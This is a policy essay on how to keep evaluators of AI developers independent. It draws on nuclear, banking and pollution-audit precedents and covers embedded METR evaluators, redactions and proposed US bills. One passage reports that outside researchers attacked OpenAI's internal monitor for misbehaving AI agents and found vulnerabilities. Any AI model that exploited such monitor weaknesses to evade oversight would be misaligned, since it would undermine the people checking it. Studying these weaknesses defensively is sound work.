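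A test based on a single number gives predictable results, but they will be consistently wrong once the number stops measuring the danger. Examiners can adapt a broad qualitative test as the danger changes, though two honest examiners may apply it differently. On the evidence here, a test with several criteria is workable when most of the criteria are questions of fact and officials must combine them in a set way.

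### Conditions for a workable test

For the five-criterion law above, that would mean roughly the following:

- The list stays short, and the criteria draw on different evidence. An attempt to steal the model weights, a sample of customer records and a conversation with staff who report to nobody in common are worth more than three readings of the same log.
- The law states the decision rule, and says who wins if the evidence is inconclusive, before anyone collects the evidence.
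- Good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a failure on a criterion that guards against catastrophe, such as the security of the weights. A score is fine for the less serious ones.
- A failed criterion leads to a second test by different people, and only a confirmed failure leads to a penalty. As in the nuclear matrix, the law says which penalty.
- Two graders score some of the cases separately, and the agency publishes how often they agree. If they do little better than chance on a criterion, the agency rewrites it or stops using it to punish anyone.
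- The agency can change the numbers on a fixed schedule, after public comment, without waiting for a new law.

Most of these conditions would also reduce entanglement, because they leave less for a developer and an official to settle in private. Second tests would add some contact, but only for companies that had failed part of the first test. With the error rates above, 77% of compliant companies would never meet the second team.

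However, updating the numbers makes officials less independent of developers, because they will need developers' help to find out which numbers are still meaningful. They can at least ask for that help in public and from all the developers at once.

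## Inspectors stationed inside the companies

American regulators have kept inspectors at permanent desks in nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and in the largest banks for decades. AI evaluators have had such desks only since October 2026, when Anthropic gave them to six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. Nuclear plants and banks therefore provide a much longer record for testing whether deep, continuing access makes inspectors less independent of the companies they check.

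### Residents at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent its first resident inspectors to power plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its long-standing policy is to keep at least two at each operating site, more than a hundred in all. The inspectors walk through the plant, read its logs, watch repairs and sit in on meetings. Specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas such as fire protection.

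Federal rules give resident inspectors at nuclear plants what AI companies now call employee-like access. A plant's owner must provide them with a free office and let them in immediately, on the same terms as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. An owner that refuses risks a fine and, eventually, losing its license to run the plant.

The agency also limits inspectors' ties to the companies they inspect. It chooses and pays the inspectors, forbids them to own shares in nuclear companies, and normally moves them after at most seven years at one site. Plant owners cover most of the agency's costs through fees, but they can't withhold a fee because they dislike a finding.

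Davis-Besse had resident inspectors while acid was eating into its reactor's lid. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2004 that the inspectors had information about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but were not alarmed by it. Their failure to react looks more like a lack of knowledge or attention than friendliness towards the owner.

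Officials at headquarters, much further from the plant, made a more lenient decision. In the autumn of 2001, before anyone had found the cavity, some of the agency's staff wanted the plant to shut by the end of December so that workers could check the lid for cracks. The officials let it run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had strongly influenced them, but the agency's leaders disputed this. If the inspector general was right, officials can put a company's interests first even if they have never been stationed there.

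### Examiners in the largest banks

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from banking. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had failed to act on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Many of those supervisors worked inside the banks. Beim's team interviewed staff and described an organization that deferred to the banks and discouraged disagreement. Employees were afraid to speak up, and colleagues weakened their warnings by looking for wording everyone could accept. One employee reported seeing capture within three weeks of starting the job.

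After the review, the New York Fed hired new specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, parts of which ProPublica and the radio program This American Life published in 2014. In one recording, officials talked just after questioning Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that a senior supervisor considered legal but shady. A colleague worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

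Segarra had concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. More senior supervisors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months in the job. She sued, saying it had punished her for refusing to change her finding. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts threw out her case on legal grounds without deciding what had happened. The public has also heard only a small part of her recordings, so the tapes are better evidence of how some supervisors talked than of whether her finding was right.

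The worry about discouraging Goldman suggests that the people on the recording treated its openness as a favor. A bank has no right to hide such a deal from its supervisor, and the Fed could have demanded the documents and punished a refusal. Legal power should in principle free a checker from depending on a company's goodwill, but it helps only if officials know what to ask for and are willing to ask.

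A large team of inspectors can also leave an important office uncovered. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its chief investment office in London. The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the New York Fed and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another bank regulator, worked inside the bank, but that neither agency had anyone in that office.

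### New and returning inspectors

These cases don't show how much permanently stationing inspectors contributed to the failures, because other things also went wrong. Restaurants allow a better comparison, because Florida inspects tens of thousands of them and often changes the inspector. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee studied inspections there from 2003 to 2010 and found that inspectors new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making a second visit. The gap was wider when the previous inspector had visited many times.

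Growing leniency could explain the gap, but so could differences in what inspectors look for. A restaurant's owner learns to fix whatever the usual inspector cares about, so someone who checks other things will find more problems, even if the usual inspector has stayed strict. Either explanation is a reason to change inspectors, but only growing leniency would be evidence of entanglement.

George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah compared the results of Food and Drug Administration plant inspections with later product recalls, which gave them a measure of accuracy that did not depend on the inspector's own report. Inspection results predicted future quality less reliably when the investigator had inspected the same plant before. The study doesn't establish whether the returning investigators had become friendlier or merely less alert.

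Two studies of banks suggest otherwise. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used the fact that each Federal Reserve Bank pays most attention to the largest banks in its district. A bank that is among the largest in a district of small banks therefore gets more of its supervisors' hours than a bank of the same size in a district of larger banks. The closely supervised banks held less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

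The other study, by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, covers savings institutions in five southern states. In 1983 the office that supervised them moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Most of its examiners chose not to go, and the number of examinations fell sharply. Kandrac and Schlusche found that these institutions took more risks than similar ones elsewhere and that more of them failed.

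The two sets of results are compatible, because the restaurant and plant studies measure the effect of the same person returning, while the bank studies measure the effect of more or less supervision. A regulator can therefore keep inspectors at a company permanently and still rotate the individuals. But rotation uses up more time when the work takes long to learn. If a new evaluator needs three months to understand how an AI developer trains and tests its models, learning takes up a quarter of a one-year term, 12.5% of a two-year term and less than 4% of a seven-year term. Two years may be about right for AI, since developers' methods change so quickly that an evaluator who stayed seven years would have to relearn most of them anyway.

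None of these studies involved inspectors stationed inside a company. Restaurant inspectors visit for an hour or two a few times a year. If even so little contact makes returning inspectors less thorough, daily contact could have a larger effect.

### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, 2026, in the first of two essays on pacing AI development, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models' alignment during training, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) reported that Anthropic would offer them desks, access badges and company laptops.

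Anthropic has already published risk reports and model descriptions that run to hundreds of pages. But Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). An evaluator who reads only those reports can't tell what is missing.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wanted AI companies to agree on common safety standards while they waited for laws, and thought the agreement would work better if permanent evaluators could verify it. A company that slows down for safety needs some assurance that its rivals are doing the same. Rivals can't inspect each other without exposing trade secrets and perhaps breaking antitrust law, but evaluators inside each company could confirm that all of them were keeping the agreement.

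Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

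Everything in the September proposal depended on the companies' consent. In his November essay, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, so that a developer could not refuse them.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluators were six researchers from METR. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story of October 15. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

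The company is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | Anything, except for redactions that they can challenge in public | No one named so far |
| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier | METR |

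SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish once the review is done. A first-tier evaluator who wants to be promoted therefore has a reason to please the company, even if nobody at Anthropic intends this. Publishing fixed conditions for promotion in advance would remove most of that incentive.

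Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models are off limits to METR. UA.News describes the same three as categories that Anthropic may remove from METR's publications. If METR cannot see this information at all, it cannot do some useful checks, such as taking a random sample of customers' requests to find out whether the company's monitoring catches dangerous ones. A company could also use legal privilege to hide details of an embarrassing incident by asking its lawyers to lead the investigation. Not seeing the architecture probably matters less for checking whether Anthropic keeps its promises, though it might matter if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to read.

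Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can describe these redactions in general terms and publicly disagree with them, without revealing the redacted material. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the arrangement is meant to let outsiders share evidence and conclusions that the company cannot publish in full because the details are commercially sensitive or could be used by criminals.

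The agreement followed some hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said disputes over redactions arise because facts a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The day before the announcement, METR had published proposals for all developers, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

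### What METR could publish in November

The closest thing so far to a trial of these terms came three weeks later, after METR had spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, using internal data and employee interviews to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said this work was separate from the new embedded team, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But it involved the same two organizations and similar rights to redact.

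METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. It also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration overall. That version put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

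METR published an unwelcome correction while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, even though METR will need the company's cooperation again. This counts against the fear that close access makes an evaluator reluctant to criticize a company.

But readers could not check the correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

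Anthropic's reason is plausible, since every other laboratory would want to know how one laboratory doubled its speed. But the same reason would justify redacting nearly any detailed evidence about the speed of AI research, including evidence that embarrassed the company. METR also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

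Redactions had caused fewer problems when METR had less access to non-public information. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that, to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages left out of the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) explained at the time that the four companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

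Three exercises on different subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, since the closer evaluators get to a company's secrets, the more their conclusions rest on evidence they can't publish. The public then has to trust the evaluators much as it used to trust the company, so the evaluators' independence matters more as their access improves.

It would help if a few officials, or experts from another organization, also read the unredacted report to confirm that the evidence supports the conclusions and judge whether each redaction protects a real secret. Judges do something similar when they privately read a document that one side wants to withhold. METR's right to complain in public is useful, but METR has no one to appeal to if Anthropic ignores the complaint.

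Zvi Mowshowitz called the original commitment excellent but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. He writes in thezvi that the companies are doing good things but do not show evaluators everything an employee would see, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakens its case, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience with the process. He expects the METR team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unread.

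Anthropic has one METR evaluator for about every 880 employees, while JPMorgan, with about 260,000 employees in 2012, had one resident examiner for every 2,400. The comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, since most of a bank's staff work in branches and offices that need little watching. But JPMorgan's 110 resident examiners missed the trades in London. Six people who choose well where to look might do better than a hundred who don't, so the right to decide where to look is worth protecting in any agreement.

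### OpenAI

In reply to Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called giving independent evaluators employee-like access a great idea and said "we will do the same", according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). OpenAI has since allowed a narrower exercise. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehavior by AI agents inside the company. METR reported on October 22 that they had found several new vulnerabilities.

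Two people found all this in three weeks, which suggests that some valuable checks need deep but not permanent access. The monitoring system was a well-defined target, so outsiders could attack it and then leave. A permanent evaluator could more easily learn whether OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and whether engineers switched the system off when it got in their way.

Evaluators at any company also need employees who will talk to them. METR's proposal for private interviews would help, because an engineer is unlikely to describe a skipped test with a manager listening. Giving evaluators badges and desks should make these conversations easier, since nobody has to book a formal meeting, but managers can also more easily notice who talks to the evaluators. A law could protect these conversations the way SB 53 protects employees who report serious risks.

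### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, would station government evaluators at AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The proposal is a discussion draft, not yet a formal bill, and has one Republican backer.

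Such evaluators would have two advantages over METR. A developer could not choose them or send them away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. The draft would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could act on their findings by blocking dangerous models. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, which might embarrass Anthropic into fixing it, but can't stop anyone from using the model.

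Anthropic's own draft bill, the AEGIS Act, falls somewhere in between. Private evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department directly about certain imminent risks, but the government would have no staff of its own inside the companies. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the result.

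Government evaluators would be more exposed to political pressure. The White House has already removed one head of the Commerce Department's testing center after four days and told the center to stop publishing its assessments. METR published its November report without asking any official for permission. A government evaluator who found that a favored company had understated a risk might write an equally good report, but the administration could keep it from the public. A law could reduce this danger by requiring the regulator to publish a summary of every evaluation within a fixed time.

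They would also be hard to recruit. Six evaluators at each of five developers would require 30 people, about as many as the whole American testing center employs. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act without a much larger budget, the government would probably have to borrow people from the companies or send evaluators who did not understand the work they were inspecting.

### Which precautions cut which ties

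Continuing access does not by itself create all five ties of entanglement. A resident nuclear inspector, for example, spends years in a plant without taking its money or owning its shares. Information seems the hardest tie to avoid, because anyone who works inside a company learns most things from its staff and wants them to keep talking. Shared aims can follow, since people who face the same problems every day tend to see them the same way. The premise is therefore too strong, although the New York Fed's experience gives some reason to take it seriously.

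Regulators have four common precautions against these ties. The ratings here are judgments, based partly on the cases above:

| Precaution | Money | Staff | Information | Jointly written rules | Shared aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | No effect | Some help | Worse at first | Some help | Good help |
| Paired inspectors from different employers | Some help | Some help | Some help | Little effect | Good help |
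| Cooling-off period before joining the company | No effect | Good help | No effect | No effect | Little effect |
| Separate reporting line | No effect | Little effect | Little effect | Some help | Some help |

Rotation has the best evidence behind it. A new evaluator has no friends at the company and no earlier verdict to defend, and is less likely to share the previous evaluator's blind spots. But newcomers depend heavily on the company's staff to explain how things work. Staggered terms reduce this problem. In a team of six with two-year terms, one person could leave every four months, and the other five could teach the replacement. They might also pass on their own habits, so an occasional visitor who had never met them would be useful.

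Paired inspectors should work for different organizations and write separate reports. METR's six people share an employer, so they do not provide six independent opinions. Even inspectors with different employers can make the same mistake if they rely on one engineer's explanation, so they should collect at least some of their evidence separately.

A cooling-off period reduces the risk that inspectors will be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there. American law sets a fairly narrow one for bank examiners. A senior examiner who was responsible for a bank during at least two of the last 12 months of government service may not accept pay from that bank for a year after leaving, but can join a different bank. A similar rule would suit AI evaluators, who could leave for another developer, a university or a government without waiting. It would not stop an evaluator from being lenient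 with one developer to impress the rest of the industry, but the studies of the revolving door suggest that many employers prefer people who have shown that they can find problems.

Separate reporting lines protect an inspector who disagrees with the team. The specialist's written view goes to a manager who does not deal with the company and so has no relationship to preserve. The nuclear regulator has a similar formal procedure, in which an employee can file a differing professional opinion and a separate panel reviews it. Such a channel might have produced a clearer record of Segarra's dispute, whichever side was right. It helps less when headquarters is more lenient than the inspector on site, as may have happened at Davis-Besse.

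None of the four does much about money, and none removes an inspector's need for the company's information. Legal rights of access help with information if officials use them routinely. When evaluators demand documents every month, a demand no longer looks like an accusation, and the company's goodwill matters less. Evaluators should also be able to enter any team's meetings without explaining why. Otherwise they may see most of the company well but miss the one team with serious problems, as with the chief investment office.

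The most promising arrangement for AI may be to pair a government evaluator with one from an organization like METR. The government evaluator could compel access and ask the regulator to block a model, while the private evaluator could publish findings the administration wanted to keep quiet. To bury a finding, a developer and a White House would have to silence two people with different employers. The two evaluators would sometimes disagree, and the law should let each publish a separate conclusion, because requiring them to agree would bring back the search for wording that everybody could accept.

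## Private verifiers and who chooses and pays them

Pairing a government evaluator with a private one doesn't settle who chooses and pays the private one. Several bills in Congress would have private organizations do most of the checking. The government would license them and act on their reports, and officials would seldom need to visit a laboratory. Officials would then avoid the daily contact that seems to have made some bank supervisors too comfortable with the banks. But the private checkers would have that contact instead, and the company would usually pay them.

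### The FRONTIER Act's two outside checks

The most detailed of these plans is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. The bill contains two separate outside checks (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The simpler one is a yearly audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. It applies to "large" developers, meaning those that over the previous three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules would stop a crude bribe, but an auditor could still go easy on a client to keep the contract.

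The other check applies to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire an independent verification organization to judge whether its framework and practices are good enough, including for models that it uses only internally. The process has six steps:

1. A new under secretary of commerce licenses verifiers. An applicant submits a plan that sets out its tests, how it will keep them up to date and what qualifications its staff have. The under secretary must find the applicant independent of the AI industry and every part of its plan adequate.
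2. The developer hires one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the department and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted version. If a federal or state official thinks a redaction goes too far, the under secretary reviews it and may read the full report in private. METR has no such appeal at Anthropic.
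6. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model.

The verifier has to apply a very loose standard: whether the developer has reduced the risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% would expect a loss of $10 billion and approve, while one who puts it at 10% would expect a loss of $100 billion and object. Nobody can yet show which estimate is right, so a developer that picks its own verifier can look for one that tends to give low estimates of the risk.

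The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers to regulations, which the department must write within 180 days. The regulations must cover where a verifier's money comes from and how independent its staff and leaders are. The bill itself sets no limit on how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer.

The rules on losing a license would push verifiers the other way. If a model turns out to be unacceptably risky, the verifier that approved the developer's practices loses its license, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore report every weakness it could think of, which might make the important ones harder to notice. The threat of a lawsuit would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from being sued over a catastrophe except for willful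 misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

Every year the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress on the market for verifiers. It would count them, assess whether they can meet demand, identify what keeps new ones from entering the market, and evaluate how independent they are from the industry. Congress would learn if all the verifiers depended on the same two clients, but the office could only recommend a remedy.

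The supply of verifiers matters because the duty to hire one starts a year after the department first licenses a verifier with room for a client. If no applicant is independent enough, the duty never starts. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the office in charge. The bill creates the position of under secretary in one line of its definitions.

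Trahan has since revised the bill, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised version keeps the private verifiers, sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Without binding standards, the verifiers would in practice decide how much risk is acceptable, which arguably should be decided by officials whom voters can remove.

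### Competition among verifiers

Third-party auditing is one of the few ideas that both large developers and safety advocates favor, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Fathom, an organization that promotes licensed verifiers, likes the FRONTIER Act because it does not write one testing method into law. Verifiers would compete and improve their methods, and the government could remove verifiers whose work failed.

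Competition among verifiers improves quality if the developers hiring them want quality, but a developer may want a fast, cheap and favorable report. The bond rating market is a discouraging precedent. Companies there pay for their own ratings and can choose who provides them. In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that when Fitch became a serious rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

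A regulator that could revoke licenses might prevent this, provided enough other verifiers remained to do the work. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited nearly all big American companies. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade taxes, prosecutors agreed not to take it to trial in return for $456 million and reforms, partly because they feared that a conviction would leave only three large firms. If there were only two or three AI verifiers, the Commerce Department would have even more reason to hesitate before revoking a license.

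With a private verifier, officials who grant licenses and read reports no longer need a developer's goodwill to get information. The verifier needs that goodwill instead, along with the developer's money, and the officials come to depend on the verifier's expertise. This could still be an improvement, since officials can replace a bad verifier more easily than they can replace OpenAI, but only if there are enough verifiers to choose from.

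### Approval before release and Gottheimer's alternative

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on private verifiers, but it requires a developer to wait for government approval before releasing a model. The July FRONTIER Act lets a developer release a model unless the Secretary of Commerce orders it to stop. If officials fall behind, a dangerous model could get released under FRONTIER, while a harmless one could be delayed under MONITOR.

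Requiring approval before release also makes a favorable report much more valuable. If a new model brought in a tenth of Anthropic's $90 million in daily revenue, a 30-day delay would cost the company $270 million. A verifier that could end the delay by signing off would be under great pressure to do so, and even more if the developer had hired it. Lawmakers who want such approval therefore have more reason to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers.

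Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to do the review itself. He argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His American AI Security Act, which he and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model.

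Evaluators may need security clearances for some of these tests, because judging whether a model's advice on a weapon would work can require classified information. The government already clears many private contractors and could clear verifiers too.

Limited capacity is a harder problem, and it affects the government as well as private verifiers. Gottheimer's bill lets a developer release its model if the review is not finished in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a similar proposal, in which the Commerce Department's testing center would do the review and the developer could also release its model if the center missed the deadline. The paper points out that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the agency can keep up with their releases.

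The NSA also has its own interests. It gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so it might see a model that is very good at finding them as both useful and dangerous. Like the Pentagon, which it is part of, it could be both a developer's customer and its judge. Outsiders would at least find private verifiers' conflicts of interest easier to discover than the NSA's.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

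The best evidence on how to choose and pay private checkers comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Starting in 1996, the state required factories that might pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater and reported it to the state's pollution board. The board could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off.

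Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system with the board over two years and published the results in 2013. Their sample was 473 plants in the areas around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

- Each plant got an auditor at random and could not choose another.
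- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Engineers from technical colleges returned to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at plants under the old system to find out how honest the ordinary audits were. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants broke the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

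Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. The plants' emissions also fell modestly, by roughly 0.2 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Those plants risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

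Many auditors worked under both systems during the same period. They reported more truthfully at plants in the new system while continuing to understate pollution at the others. The old system's problem was therefore mostly that auditors' income depended on the plants they audited. Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit program in 2015.

The experiment cannot show how much each feature contributed, because the plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

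### What would work with five developers and three verifiers

Central payment would be the easiest to apply to AI, since it does not depend on the number of companies. Random assignment would work partly. If officials drew lots each year among three verifiers, a developer could not reward a lenient report with the next contract. But each developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same verifier again, so the two would know each other well after a few years. Some draws would also assign a group that specializes in biology to judge computer security. If officials limited each draw to qualified verifiers without conflicts of interest, only one might be left.

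A verifier might also want other business from the developer. Accenture, for example, could sell Anthropic many services besides testing. Choosing verifiers at random would not remove that motive, so the law would have to bar them from selling anything else to the companies they might check.

Repeat measurements should work better for AI models than for factories. A factory's smoke changes from hour to hour, but a second team can run the same test on the same copy of a model. Suppose officials repeat a random fifth of a verifier's tests. If the verifier has falsified ten results, the chance that they repeat at least one of those is

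1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89.

The chance is only 20% for a single false result. Repeat checks are also weak evidence about matters of judgment. If a second verifier disagreed with the first about whether a framework was adequate, the first might have been dishonest, or the two might have weighed the evidence differently.

The checks must also come as a surprise. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after staff it had hired from its regulator had helped it learn which of its audits the regulator would inspect, and KPMG staff had improved the records of those audits. A similar leak would be easy in AI evaluation because the field is small.

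The FRONTIER Act already lets the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings, which is something like a repeat measurement. To come closer to the Gujarat system, Congress would have to let officials assign the verifiers and pay them from a common fund.

Two differences between Gujarat and AI limit what better payment rules could achieve. Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and chose to report false numbers, whereas an honest AI verifier could still miss a dangerous ability. The second difference is that Gujarat's pollution board could shut a factory. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior without other supporting tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits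 That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The results from Gujarat fit her view, since the plants that cleaned up most were the ones the board was most likely to punish.

### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed on July 14, 2026 that developers jointly fund a single U.S.-led standards body, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body would measure dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and the laboratories would initially help design the tests. The federal government would oversee the body.

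Hassabis hoped the body could open before the end of the year. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were among those who praised the idea, Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after the proposal that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The White House's September accord was much looser.

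According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release. The FAA may not be a good model of independence, because it let Boeing's employees approve much of the 737 MAX.

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded mainly by fees from its members. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that it writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, monitors trading for manipulation and settles disputes, all under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA is not bound by federal pay scales, so an AI body built the same way could afford to hire specialists that the Commerce Department cannot.

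FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor regularly examined the brokerage firms of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, who each ran a fraud worth billions of dollars. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that examiners had missed chances to uncover both frauds. They had received warnings about Stanford from several sources. The SEC, a government agency, did no better with Madoff. It had received detailed complaints about him and failed to act on them.

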